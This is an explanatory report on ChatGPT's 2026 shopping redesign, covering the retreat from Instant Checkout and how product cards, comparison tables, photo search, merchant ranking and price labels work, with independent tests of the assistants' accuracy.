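# ChatGPT's March 2026 shopping relaunch: finding, comparing and buying products

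## What OpenAI launched in March 2026 and what it replaced

ChatGPT has answered shopping questions with pictures, prices and links to shops since April 2025. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a redesign with visual browsing, side-by-side comparison and search by photo. In the same announcement, it set aside Instant Checkout, which had let people in the United States pay for a product without leaving the chat. OpenAI would now concentrate on helping people choose products, and shops would take payment on their own websites or in their own apps inside ChatGPT.

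When someone asks ChatGPT for running shoes under $100, the answer includes product cards, each showing one product with an image, a price and usually a rating. The merchant is the business that sells the shoes, takes the payment and handles delivery and returns. Merchants can send OpenAI a product feed, a structured file or data stream listing their products, prices and stock. If the shopper chooses a pair, ChatGPT sends them to the merchant's website or app to buy it, a step called the hand-off. The conversion rate is the share of shoppers shown or sent to a product who buy it. If 200 people follow the link to the shoes and six buy a pair, the conversion rate is 3%.

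### The announcement of 24 March

OpenAI released the redesign over that week to its free tier and its paid plans for individuals (Go, Plus and Pro). According to OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), shoppers can state a budget, preferences and constraints, browse the results as pictures, upload an image to find similar items, and narrow the choice by continuing the conversation. ChatGPT can also show products side by side with their prices, reviews and features.

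OpenAI said it had improved the speed, relevance and product coverage of ChatGPT's shopping results. It also said that results would be more up to date and that searching that used to take hours would take seconds. It published no measurements, so nobody outside the company can say how much faster or more complete the results became.

OpenAI intended part of the improvement to come from better data. It extended the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard it had developed with the payments company Stripe for handling orders, so that merchants could also use it to send product feeds and promotions. Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair had already connected. Individual merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify did not have to do anything, because their product data reached ChatGPT through Shopify Catalog, the platform's pooled product data.

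On the same day, Walmart introduced a ChatGPT app, a third-party interface that runs inside ChatGPT. Customers could use it to link their Walmart accounts, use the retailer's loyalty scheme and pay through Walmart. The app was available in web browsers first, and phone support was to follow.

### What was new and what was not

EMARKETER's *OpenAI revamps its shopping experience* said the announcement gave few specifics about how the new functions differed from the existing ones. The earlier releases support this criticism.

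OpenAI introduced product cards in ChatGPT on 28 April 2025. A query such as "best 4K monitor under $500" returned a scrollable row of cards with images, star ratings, prices and summaries of user reviews, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Gains New Shopping Features With Visual Search and More*. OpenAI offered the feature worldwide, including to free users and people without an account. It started with fashion, beauty, home goods and electronics. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI adds shopping features to ChatGPT Search* reported that the company neither sold placement in the results nor took a commission on sales. Users bought products on the merchant's website because, as TechSpot noted, ChatGPT could not complete a transaction itself. The March 2026 hand-off to merchants was largely a return to this arrangement.

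Shoppers could also already compare products, refine results and search for lookalikes in the shopping research mode that OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) announced on 24 November 2025. That mode took several minutes to produce a buyer's guide, so the likeliest gain for shoppers in March was a shorter wait. The changes for merchants were more clearly new: the use of the ACP for product data, Walmart's app, and OpenAI's retreat from its own checkout.

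OpenAI added the "Try on" button and the option to save products to a list on 1 October 2026, after the March redesign, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The button works for clothes and accessories and generates a picture of the shopper wearing the item.

### How Instant Checkout worked

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025 for users in the United States on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes how a purchase worked. The user asked a shopping question and ChatGPT showed products from across the web. Products that supported Instant Checkout had a "Buy" button. The user tapped it, confirmed the order, shipping address and payment details, and completed the purchase in the chat. Subscribers could pay with the card OpenAI already had on file. Axios reported that other options included Apple Pay, Google Pay and typing in a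 card number.

ChatGPT then sent the order to the merchant's own system through the ACP. The merchant could accept or decline it. If it accepted, it charged the customer through its usual payment provider, shipped the goods and dealt with any questions or returns. The merchant remained the "merchant of record", the seller formally responsible for the transaction. The payment travelled as an encrypted token that worked only for a specific amount and merchant, so ChatGPT did not hand over a card number that the merchant could charge again at will.

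Shoppers paid nothing extra, but merchants paid OpenAI a fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI called the fee small and did not disclose the amount at launch. In January 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that it was 4% for Shopify merchants, on top of Shopify's normal charges. OpenAI had not confirmed the figure at that point, according to InternetRetailing's *Shopify merchants face 4% OpenAI fee on ChatGPT sales, reports The Information* (2026). Merchants could turn off sales through ChatGPT and still appear in its answers with a link to their own websites. Retail Brew's *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee* (2026) noted that Google's and Microsoft's rival assistants charged nothing for the time being.

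The fee mattered to OpenAI because most people use ChatGPT for free. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there*, about 5% of users pay, and the company had been counting on checkout commissions for income beyond subscriptions.

A commission could also influence the ranking. OpenAI said that it ranked products purely by relevance and gave no preference to items with Instant Checkout. But it also said that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered whether each had enabled Instant Checkout, along with availability, price, quality and whether the merchant was the primary seller. OpenAI's current help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, lists similar factors for ranking merchants but no longer includes checkout.

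The most awkward restriction was that each purchase could contain only one item. OpenAI promised to add multi-item carts and to expand to more merchants and countries. An early exception was the ChatGPT app from Instacart, a grocery delivery company. The app, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 8 December, let users fill a grocery cart and pay for it through Instant Checkout.

Instacart was one of only a few large partners. Etsy sellers were available from the first day. OpenAI said that more than a million Shopify merchants would follow soon, including Glossier, SKIMS, Spanx and Vuori. Shopify promised its merchants sales in the chat with "no links or redirects" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Walmart (2025) announced on 14 October that it would join, and from November it sold about 200,000 products this way, according to The Paypers.

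In January, The Information's reporter Ann Gehan wrote that most Shopify merchants would be able to sell directly through ChatGPT and other assistants from the 26th. By early March, only a handful were doing so.

### How OpenAI withdrew it

The retreat became public within about two days, much of it at Morgan Stanley's annual San Francisco investor conference for technology, media and telecom companies.

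On 3 March Harley Finkelstein, Shopify's president, told the Morgan Stanley technology conference that only about a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools. The next day Daniel Danker, who runs AI and product design at Walmart, called buying inside ChatGPT the "most rudimentary" version of the experience and "a very temporary moment in time". He said customers would no longer see it a month later, according to Walmart's transcript, *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026* (2026). Walmart would replace it with Sparky, its own shopping assistant, inside ChatGPT.

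Two hours after Danker's session began, The Information reported that OpenAI was scaling back its shopping plans. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the site that checkouts would take place in apps that plug into ChatGPT, instead of directly from product listings. News outlets quote the spokesperson slightly differently. In the fullest version, which Landymore quotes in *OpenAI’s Pivot Into Shopping Has Been a Disaster*, Instant Checkout is "transitioning to apps, where purchases can occur more seamlessly".

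Shares in the travel sites Expedia and Tripadvisor, which had looked exposed to competition from AI assistants, rose by 8% and 13% the day after the news, Landymore reports. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen called the reversal a "stunning admission".

The date the "Buy" button disappeared is less clear. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates the removal to 4 March, for Shopify merchants and other retailers alike, but that same evening Danker said customers could still buy from Walmart in the chat. In its 24 March announcement, OpenAI said only that it was letting merchants use their own checkouts while it focused on product discovery. The safest conclusion is that OpenAI confirmed the change on 4 March and explained it on 24 March, and that the feature went out of use around then.

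Shopify had a replacement ready. On 11 March it emailed merchants to say that buyers would soon be able to find their products and complete purchases "inside ChatGPT", as Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026) reported. That wording is easy to misread, because when the integration went live on 24 March, ChatGPT handed shoppers off to the merchant's own online store, which opened in a browser window within the ChatGPT app.

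### A dozen merchants or thirty

Accounts differ on how many Shopify merchants ever used Instant Checkout. *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, by the research firm Forrester, cites The Information's count of only a dozen live merchants, but Shopify had confirmed to Forrester about a month earlier that the number was closer to 30 and rising.

Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that Finkelstein's dozen covered merchants selling through AI tools in general, including ChatGPT and Google's. This sharpens the conflict, because the wider category had the smaller number at a later date. Some merchants may have dropped out in between, Finkelstein may have been speaking loosely on stage, or the two counts may define "live" differently. Shopify has millions of merchants, so even the higher count is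 a tiny fraction of them.

*Shopify is pushing forward with agents and AI* (Marketing Brew, 2026) reports that Finkelstein attributed the shortage of merchants to the AI companies, whose applications had given merchants only limited access. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but reporting on OpenAI supports him. The Decoder, summarising The Information, writes that OpenAI had to bring each retailer on board individually.

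### Why it did not last

The reason OpenAI gave on 24 March was that the first version of Instant Checkout had not offered merchants as much flexibility as the company wanted to provide. Earlier that month, a spokesperson had similarly told The Information that apps would give merchants greater control, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Moves Commerce Focus to Brand-Owned ChatGPT Apps*.

Retailers' complaints fit this explanation well. In October 2025 an executive at a large specialty retailer said the feature would need live inventory, coupons and promotions, customer data, a link to the loyalty programme and in-store collection before it was ready. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) concludes that it was never ready. Danker made a similar case for Sparky at the March conference. Once customers log in to Walmart's app, the retailer can add the new item to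 a cart they have been filling all week, apply their membership benefits and suggest other things to buy. It could do little of that with Instant Checkout. Marshal Cohen, chief retail adviser at the market research firm Circana, told Modern Retail that a shop that lets someone else control its customers becomes a mere supplier of commodities.

OpenAI's explanation leaves out that people were not buying much through ChatGPT. A person familiar with the project told The Information that OpenAI's staff had realised users researched products in ChatGPT but did not buy them there. That is one anonymous source, but two merchants have said much the same on the record. Etsy told Modern Retail that it had not seen a large volume of sales from Instant Checkout, though ChatGPT's recommendations did send visitors to its site. Walmart found that shoppers bought far less often in the chat than when they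 clicked through to its website. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) also reported Walmart's result on the day of the relaunch.

The shortage of merchants probably explains most of the low sales for Shopify's shops, but not for Etsy, which had millions of items on offer, or Walmart, which had 200,000. The single-item limit is a more likely explanation for those two. Danker told Wired that customers feared receiving five boxes when they wanted one, and that they did not want to buy one item separately while others sat in their Walmart cart. If he is right, the poor sales are stronger evidence against this particular checkout than against paying in a chat.

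Forrester is more sceptical of the idea itself and calls demand for it unproven. In its March 2026 survey of adults in the United States, Britain and Canada who regularly use AI assistants to find answers, completing a purchase was the least common use, while asking general questions and researching products were the most common. The finding is weaker than it looks because OpenAI had launched Instant Checkout only in the United States, so many respondents may never have been able to use it.

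Outside analysts also point to problems with product data. Forrester faults the lack of inventory planning. The assistants generally had access only to what a shop's website listed for sale, so they could show items that were out of stock or that the merchant had never meant to sell through a chatbot. Leigh McKenzie of Semrush, the marketing software company that owns Search Engine Land, argues in that site's *OpenAI’s big ChatGPT Instant Checkout plan just changed* that keeping tens of millions of product listings consistent in real time takes a decade to solve, and that Google has already solved it. He adds that shoppers return to payment methods they already trust, such as Apple Pay, although Instant Checkout did accept Apple Pay.

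EMARKETER and Landymore also mention fraud, disputes and refunds as burdens, but this criticism fits OpenAI's design less well because the merchant handled returns and customer support. Sales tax was a more concrete problem. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that as of February 2026, five months after the launch, OpenAI had still not built a system to collect and remit state sales taxes.

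These explanations are mostly compatible. A checkout without loyalty points or a shared cart gives retailers little reason to join and shoppers little reason to use it, and weak sales make it hard to justify the work on tax and inventory. OpenAI cited the part of this that concerned its partners.

Some retailers still planned to take payment in the chat. On the day of the relaunch, Gap said it would sell directly within Google's Gemini, and Sephora planned to add a checkout to its own ChatGPT app later. OpenAI returned to payments in November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay after the user approves.

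## Describing what you want, refining it and searching with a photo

When the wording of a question suggests that a person wants to buy something, ChatGPT includes product cards and ways to buy in its answer. The shopper does not need to switch on a shopping mode. OpenAI calls this cue shopping intent, and the example on its help page is a request for help finding costumes for a dog. The page does not explain how ChatGPT tells a shopping question from ordinary curiosity, so a shopper who gets only text may have to ask for products explicitly.

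### What the first answer looks like

A TechRadar reporter tested the redesign with five open-ended requests in *ChatGPT just made its shopping tools more visual*. He asked for an everyday backpack that looked professional without feeling bulky, and ChatGPT returned several quite different bags, each with an image, a short description and a reason to consider it. A request for a gift for someone who loves cooking and cosy nights brought up a cast-iron skillet, a throw blanket and spice blends, and a request for a simple home coffee setup brought up a coffee maker, a grinder and matching mugs. A keyword search would have handled the gift and coffee requests poorly because neither named a product to search for. He thought some descriptions paraphrased marketing copy, and he did not report checking whether the products were in stock or good value.

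In a larger test in September 2026, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) put 117 product questions written by real users to the logged-out version of ChatGPT, three times each. The questions were typically eight words long. Among the answers that named a product, 71% grouped the picks by category, 79% expressed a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", and 82% also asked a question to narrow the choice. Shoppers therefore usually see products before they have to give more detail, and can ignore the question if one of the products already suits them.

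The same request can bring up different products. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared repeated answers by dividing the number of products that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.178 for ChatGPT and 0.287 for Google's Gemini. If two answers list five products each, 0.178 means they share only one or two. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted one phone under two slightly different names as two products. The sessions were logged out with no history, so differences between users cannot explain the variation. A shopper who dislikes the first set can reasonably repeat the request in a new chat.

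The format has changed since that test. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 with Intelligent UI, a feature that lets ChatGPT mix text, pictures and interactive elements to suit the question. GPT-6 can also start answering while it is still searching and add results as it finds them, so the first products shown may not be the full set.

### How ChatGPT selects products

OpenAI lists what ChatGPT considers when choosing products, but gives no formula or weights. The list starts with the user's query and its context, which includes memory (details ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and custom instructions (standing directions the user writes in the settings). A user whose custom instructions say they prefer affordable things may see cheaper products without mentioning money in the question.

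ChatGPT combines this with structured data, such as prices and product descriptions, from merchants' product feeds and outside data providers, and with other third-party content. OpenAI can exclude an item altogether under its safety standards and product policies.

The list also includes the model's own prior answer, which ChatGPT generates before it considers any new search results. According to Search Engine Land's *How ChatGPT search ranks products and merchants*, ChatGPT uses this answer to work out which qualities matter for the request, such as price or ease of use. If the answer also names products, those that were well known when OpenAI trained the model could have an advantage over newer ones. OpenAI neither confirms nor rules this out.

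These criteria are older than the redesign. Search Engine Land described nearly the same list, with the same dog costume example, in the week after OpenAI announced product cards in 2025. The clearest difference is that OpenAI did not yet accept data feeds directly from merchants.

In 2025, OpenAI's Adam Fry told Wired that ChatGPT was trying to understand how people review and talk about a product, rather than looking for specific signals in an algorithm, as Search Engine Land reported. That may describe how the model reads reviews, but it understates the role of structured data, since a shopper's budget is of little use without prices to compare it with.

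On 31 October 2026, OpenAI still stated on its help page that ChatGPT selected products independently and that OpenAI's partnerships did not influence the selection. By 5 December, the company had removed that sentence but kept the statement that product results are not ads. The removal does not prove that ChatGPT now selects products differently.

### Refining the results and correcting a mistake

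OpenAI uses the dog costumes to explain how the details a shopper gives change the results. If someone asks only for goofy costumes, ChatGPT may consider the available options, their prices and reviews, and how easy they are to use. If the shopper mentions a budget of $30, ChatGPT focuses more on price. OpenAI does not promise that every costume will cost less than $30, so the shopper still has to check the prices.

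ChatGPT may leave out products based on a shopper's dislikes. For example, if the shopper has said that they dislike clowns, it may leave out clown costumes. OpenAI admits that this could be a misreading, because a person who dislikes clowns might still be happy to dress a dog as one. The mistake is hard to notice because the shopper sees only the remaining costumes. The main clue is an oddly narrow selection. The shopper can correct the mistake by telling ChatGPT that clown costumes are fine and asking it to adjust the results.

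The dislike may come from a conversation months earlier. On 5 May 2026 OpenAI began adding a Sources icon below answers. It opens a list of the saved memories, past chats and custom instructions that helped personalise the answer, though OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor. The user can correct or delete an entry, or mark it as not relevant. Correcting the entry is worthwhile if the same preference keeps spoiling results, because a remark in one chat may not carry over to the next.

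Personal history is especially unhelpful when the purchase is for someone else. A person who buys only black clothes may not want ChatGPT to apply that habit to a niece's birthday present. A temporary chat avoids this because by default it uses neither memory nor custom instructions.

Users can also add requirements, ask for alternatives or reject the whole approach in later messages. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model on 24 June 2026 partly to handle this better. It said the model would keep track of context across messages, address more of the constraints in a complicated request, and adapt instead of repeating itself when a user objected. It also promised more relevant options for people shopping locally. OpenAI gave no test results with the announcement and has since replaced that model, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

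Research on other shopping assistants suggests that people should state their firm requirements in the first message. In the clothes-shopping study *ConvApparel* (2026), most conversations ended within three turns. *MMShopBench* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 289 real conversations in which people sent photos to a Chinese-language shopping assistant. The typical shopper took four turns to state every requirement, and the slowest took twelve. The studies involved different people and systems, so their numbers can't be compared exactly. Still, a shopper who leaves the budget or size for later may settle on something before mentioning it.

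### Searching with a photo

A photo helps when a shopper can recognise a style but cannot name it. The shopper uploads it in the chat and asks for similar products. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is turning into a shopping platform* describes how OpenAI illustrated the March 2026 update with a photo of a shirt. Before the update, ChatGPT responded to the photo with general style tips and brand names. Afterwards, it showed specific shirts with images and prices, and a table comparing their fabric, fit and price range.

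OpenAI's launch post also showed a search for lounge chairs that matched a style, and a grid of wrap dresses with tags for filtering them. Tags like these suit visible features such as colour or sleeve length, which shoppers often want to change while keeping the general look.

Shoppers can use a photo to show the style they want and text to specify changes and a price limit. When OpenAI introduced its slower shopping research mode in November 2025, it suggested uploading a picture of a dress and asking for a similar one that was full length and cost less than $250.

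OpenAI does not explain on its help page how ChatGPT matches pictures, but the system that Hao and colleagues built for their tests uses a common method. Software turns the shopper's photo into a long list of numbers describing its appearance, does the same for every product picture in a catalogue, and returns the products whose numbers are closest. Because the numbers describe the whole picture, a patterned rug under a lamp may affect the results more than the lamp does. The researchers therefore let the AI model crop the photo to the part that fitted the request before searching. ChatGPT may or may not do something similar, but a shopper can crop the picture and name the object in the message.

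Finding something similar is also much easier than finding the same thing. A photo does not show how much storage a phone has, and it may not show whether a jacket is leather or a good imitation. Size is often impossible to judge without something of known size beside the object. Models from successive years can look identical.

AI models have trouble with such distinctions even when they have more than a photo. *PURE* (You, Wang et al., 2026) tested ten models on 1,457 questions about pairs of online product listings, many of which included text as well as pictures. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers used before GPT-6, answered 79.7% of all the questions correctly. It scored 54.4% on questions about which difference, if any, made two listings separate variants of a product, such as another colour or heel height. When it had to judge from two images whether they showed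 the same variant, it scored 92.3%. The model seems to have less trouble with visible differences than with deciding which details in a listing matter.

These scores probably understate how well the model would do on everyday products, because the researchers built the questions from pairs that two other matching systems had got wrong. They also tested the model without ChatGPT's product search. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that two products are the same because their pictures match.

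A close-up of the label helps, though GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered only 65.9% of the questions about text printed on products and packaging. Typing the model number into the chat is safer. OpenAI advises shoppers to confirm the size and colour options with the merchant before buying.

### Trying on clothes and saving products

In October 2026, OpenAI added a "Try on" button to product listings. The shopper selects it and takes or uploads a selfie. In *ChatGPT just borrowed one of Google Shopping's best tricks*, Oberoi (2026) reports that ChatGPT also asked him for a full-body photo, a step missing from OpenAI's instructions.

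The feature also works with clothes that ChatGPT did not recommend. OpenAI's instructions cover uploading a picture of a garment, and Oberoi got it to work with a link to an overcoat. He then uploaded a photo of an outfit he liked and asked for similar products and a try-on, and ChatGPT provided both. He considers this combination the feature's main strength, since a shopper can start with somebody else's outfit, find something similar to buy and see how it looks on them in one conversation.

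OpenAI warns that the generated pictures may not represent the product or the person exactly and do not guarantee fit or size. ChatGPT makes the picture from photographs and never asks for the shopper's measurements, so a jacket that is too tight across the shoulders can look comfortable in the image. The try-on can help shoppers decide whether they like a colour or cut. For size, OpenAI refers them to the merchant's measurements, product details and return policy.

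ChatGPT keeps the reference photos for later try-ons, so shoppers don't have to upload them again, but pictures of their face and body stay in their account. They can replace or delete the photos under Settings > Personalization > Reference photos.

Shoppers can add any product to Favorites by selecting its bookmark icon. They can also sort saved products into folders, for example one for each room of a new flat, and return to them in the ChatGPT Library. Saving is more useful here than in an ordinary shop because asking the same question again may not show the same product.

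### When a search box works better

In its March 2026 announcement, OpenAI conceded that shopping on the web is easy for people who already know what they want. Someone replacing a printer cartridge can type its number into a shop's search box and finish in a minute. A conversation adds little to that purchase and could lead the shopper to a similar cartridge that does not fit. The same goes for repeat orders and for any item whose exact model and size the shopper already knows.

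A shop's own search is also better for seeing everything available. OpenAI says ChatGPT may not show every product that exists, whereas a shop's category page can list its whole range, and its price filter applies a strict limit. For a common item with simple requirements, such as white cotton towels under $20, ChatGPT is unlikely to do better than the filter.

Conversation suits purchases that are hard to decide on, such as gifts, sets of things that must go together, and products with several competing requirements, like a pushchair that folds small but copes with rough ground. When it launched shopping research, OpenAI said the mode did especially well in detail-heavy categories such as electronics, beauty, kitchen appliances and sports equipment. That was the company's own assessment of a slower mode, but explanations in ordinary chat are also more useful when a shopper has more details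 to weigh.

In practice some people use both, getting a product's name from an assistant and then looking it up in a search engine. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked people's conversations with ChatGPT and four other assistants to their later browsing at twenty large retailers. People searched for a product by name after 9.3% of the answers that specifically named it, about 24 times the usual rate. The total number of searches that day did not fall detectably.

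Shoppers don't always follow that order. On the travel platform studied in *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026), 53% of the customer journeys that involved both chat and search had chat between searches, while 26% had chat first. Long journeys inflate the larger figure because they leave more room for switching back and forth. Hotels also differ from shoes or headphones because their price and availability depend on the dates. But the pattern makes sense for goods too. A shopper might search for hiking boots, ask ChatGPT which of the features on the page matter for wet ground, then return to the shop's menus to pick the size and width.

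## Comparing products and reading prices, ratings and labels

Before March 2026, ChatGPT usually showed three or four product cards in a row, and shoppers who wanted to know how the products differed had to read the accompanying text or ask. Since the relaunch, many answers have included a comparison table with a column for each product and a row for each feature.

### The comparison table

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Evertune, a company that helps brands appear in AI answers, reviewed about 21,000 ChatGPT responses to shopping prompts in 11 product categories. *The New Face of ChatGPT Shopping* (Robinson, 2026) reports that almost 6,400, or 30%, contained a table. The prompts were Evertune's own, so the share may differ for real shoppers' questions.

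Nearly every table compared prices, but the other rows depended on the product. For Wi-Fi routers, ChatGPT compared the Wi-Fi standard, speed class and ease of setup. For headphones, it compared noise cancellation, sound quality and battery life, and for pet food the rows included bag size and ingredient quality. Shoppers can look up some of these on the manufacturer's website, but others, such as sound quality and ease of setup, are judgements that look equally factual in a table.

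ChatGPT shows its picks in a row headed "Best for" or "Best use", which appeared in 88% of the tables. The entries can be very specific, such as "outdoor use" for a power strip or "a night out" for a purse. But about 43% contained the word "budget" or "cheap", and another 19% contained "overall" or "all-around", which Robinson treats as marking ChatGPT's top pick.

The budget winner is the cheapest of the few products in the table, but ChatGPT may have left out cheaper ones. The overall winner depends on how ChatGPT weighs price against everything else, so a shopper with different priorities could reasonably choose another product. In the September 2026 test by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT called at least one product "best" in 73% of the answers that named any, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for the AI summaries in Google Search. When the researchers repeated a question,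 the "best" label appeared or disappeared for 27% to 40% of questions, depending on the service. ChatGPT also tends to suggest different products each time, so the winner of one table may not appear in the next.

Shoppers can change the table by asking ChatGPT. OpenAI suggests asking it to compare products, explain trade-offs or offer alternatives. Someone choosing a pushchair could ask for rows for folded size and weight, which are easier to check than a row on "convenience".

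Shopping answers still included an average of four cards in June 2026, according to the marketing firm Profound, although Robinson describes the table as a replacement for the row of cards.

### Titles, labels and reviews on a product card

Profound analysed 812,190 product cards from about 201,000 shopping answers, along with the network data behind them. Besides a price and rating, a card may show a merchant and the number of reviews. Selecting the card opens a panel with more pictures and details, and usually a list of merchants.

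About 87% of the cards came from ChatGPT's crawl of the web and 13% from merchants' product feeds. For the crawled products, ChatGPT took the details directly from a merchant just under a quarter of the time and otherwise relied on its own search or Google's shopping data. In total, only about a third of all cards used details taken directly from a merchant.

ChatGPT may write a product's title itself. Merchants often use different names for the same product, so ChatGPT simplifies titles and descriptions to make the results easier to read. A shortened title can omit the detail that separates two versions, such as a phone's storage size or a television's model year.

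ChatGPT also generates the labels on some product pictures, such as "Budget-friendly" and "Most popular". OpenAI warns that these are not verified and may not reflect all available market data. "Budget-friendly" might mean that reviewers often mention good value, even if another product costs less. Profound found labels on only 2.4% of the cards in first place and 1% of those in fourth place or lower, and only about a tenth of all labels concerned value. A cheaper product may therefore have no "Budget-friendly" label.

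ChatGPT also writes the review summaries itself, condensing what people commonly liked and disliked in reviews on public websites. OpenAI doesn't verify the reviews or the ratings. PPC Land (2025) reported at the original launch that the star ratings and review counts came from outside data providers that pooled them, so they might not match the rating on any particular website. A difference between ChatGPT's rating and a shop's, such as 4.6 stars versus 4.1, is therefore not necessarily an error.

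A summary can also make a rare fault seem common. Consumer Reports' *Can You Use AI to Help You Buy a Car?* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes found owners' complaints on Reddit and other forums and presented the problems as widespread, though the magazine's own reliability surveys showed that some were relatively rare. Owners have more reason to post when their car breaks than when it works, and a summary of their posts does not correct for that.

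Accounts differ on which websites ChatGPT relies on most. Profound reports that about a third of the citations in shopping answers are to Reddit. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recorded what logged-out users in the Netherlands would see, and found TechRadar and Tom's Guide most often. More than half of the websites shown in their test were editorial or review sites. The different samples may explain the gap. In the Netherlands test, ChatGPT displayed at least one source in 79% of its answers, so shoppers can usually see where some of the advice came from.

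The number of reviews may also be linked to where a product appears. In Profound's data, the typical card in first place had 787 reviews, while the typical card in fourth place or lower had 352. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT ranks products higher because they have more reviews, since popular products also get more attention elsewhere. Still, a good new product with few reviews may be further down the row.

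### Which merchant comes first

ChatGPT typically shows three or more merchant links for each product, according to Evertune's *As ChatGPT Revamps Shopping, These Retailers Still Dominate*. Walmart appeared in 83% of the responses with shopping results, eBay in 75% and Target in 63%. People also sell used goods on eBay, so it is worth checking the condition of an unusually cheap item.

In April 2025, outside data providers largely determined the order of merchants, and OpenAI did not rank them by price or shipping terms. OpenAI now says it ranks merchants on factors such as availability, price, quality, and whether the merchant makes the product or is its primary seller. Its help page for shopping research lists the same factors. OpenAI does not define quality or say how much each factor counts, so a shopper cannot work out why one merchant is above another. OpenAI also expects to tailor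 the order more closely to each user's preferences.

The order of merchants matters because the price on the product card is usually the first merchant's price, which OpenAI warns may not be the lowest available. In Profound's data, the card always took its price from the first merchant when there was a list of merchants. When there was no list, as with about 36% of the cards in first place, ChatGPT searched for the exact product title and used the price it found.

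This makes it risky to compare prices between cards. If one pair of headphones is listed at $20 more than another, it may really be more expensive, or ChatGPT may have put a pricier shop first. A shopper choosing on price should open both cards and compare the lowest offers.

Inside the panel, ChatGPT tries to highlight the cheapest offer, which may have a "Best price" label when more than one merchant sells the product. The label covers only offers available to ChatGPT. It may also be out of date, because merchants' changes to prices or shipping terms can take time to appear, and OpenAI does not say how long. During a short sale, the label could easily be on the wrong shop's offer.

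### An invented example with three merchants

Suppose three merchants offer the same blender to a shopper whose local 8% sales tax also applies to shipping. All the figures are invented.

| Merchant | Listed price | Shipping | Tax | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | $94.00 | $15.00 | $8.72 | $117.72 |
| B | $98.00 | $8.00 | $8.48 | $114.48 |
| C, the maker | $103.00 | free | $8.24 | $111.24 |

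If ChatGPT ranks the maker first, the product card shows $103. The shopper opens the panel and finds A at $94. If the "Best price" label is based on the listed price, A gets it. But after shipping and tax, A is the most expensive of the three and C is the cheapest, at $6.48 less than A. Shipping causes most of this reversal, and the tax on the shipping charge adds slightly to it.

Which merchant is cheapest also depends on the shopper. Someone whose membership gives them free shipping from A would pay $101.52 there, less than at either of the others. ChatGPT may not have the membership information, so the only reliable comparison is between the final totals on the merchants' checkout pages.

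### Shopping research and OpenAI's own test

In OpenAI's slower shopping research mode, the user describes what they need and answers questions such as what their budget is, who the product is for and which features they care about. ChatGPT then searches the web for prices, stock, reviews and specifications. While it works, the user can mark its suggestions "Not interested" or "More like this". ChatGPT then produces a guide to the top products, their main differences and the trade-offs. OpenAI recommended an ordinary chat for checking a single price or feature.

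The mode launched in November 2025 with a version of GPT-5 mini that OpenAI had trained for shopping through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. To evaluate it, OpenAI wrote difficult requests with many requirements and measured what it called product accuracy, the percentage of products in each response that met the user's requirements, such as price, colour, material and specifications. A response that listed five laptops, three of which met every requirement, would score 60%.

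OpenAI said the model cited product details from the web more accurately than its other models. But it warned that shopping research could still get prices and availability wrong, and told users to check the merchant's website.

The measure suits the task because it penalises ChatGPT for listing products that don't qualify. But a response could score 100% and still miss a better or cheaper laptop. OpenAI also wrote the test for its own product. The result applies to a model from 2025, so it is weak evidence of how accurate GPT-6 is a year later.

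### Independent tests of prices and stock

The most useful figures on prices come from Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims. In September 2026 it asked each of 220 questions five times on the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The products included laptops, televisions, mattresses and sunscreen. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), the researchers could verify 913 of the price answers, and 85% of those matched the current listed price. Among those that didn't match, the median error was $300.

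The researchers found "almost no middle ground between exactly right and badly wrong". The large errors could come from quoting the price of another model or configuration, but they are easy to notice on the merchant's page.

The 85% covers all four services together. ChatGPT's paid version had a 17% rate of what Product.ai called costly errors, compared with 14% for Perplexity's paid version, 21% for Claude's and 54% for Gemini's.

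The study became better known for another figure, 86%, which *Study* (Cawley, 2026), an article for the technology site Tech.co, described as how often the models were wrong. The figure is actually the share of questions that produced a repeatable conflict over some checkable fact. If three services gave the right screen size and the fourth kept giving the wrong one, the question would count as a conflict even though most of the answers were correct. More usefully, the share was 97% for questions comparing two products and 75% for simple factual ones. Comparisons are more prone to error because they contain more facts, and this also applies to comparison tables.

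Assistants also tend to give a price when the official website has none. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) describes a test by BeSeenByAI, which sells services to make websites more visible to AI. The company asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity for 136 brands' prices. None of the brands' websites listed a price, but 78.5% of the answers gave one. Some of those prices may have been right, since the assistants also searched review and comparison sites.

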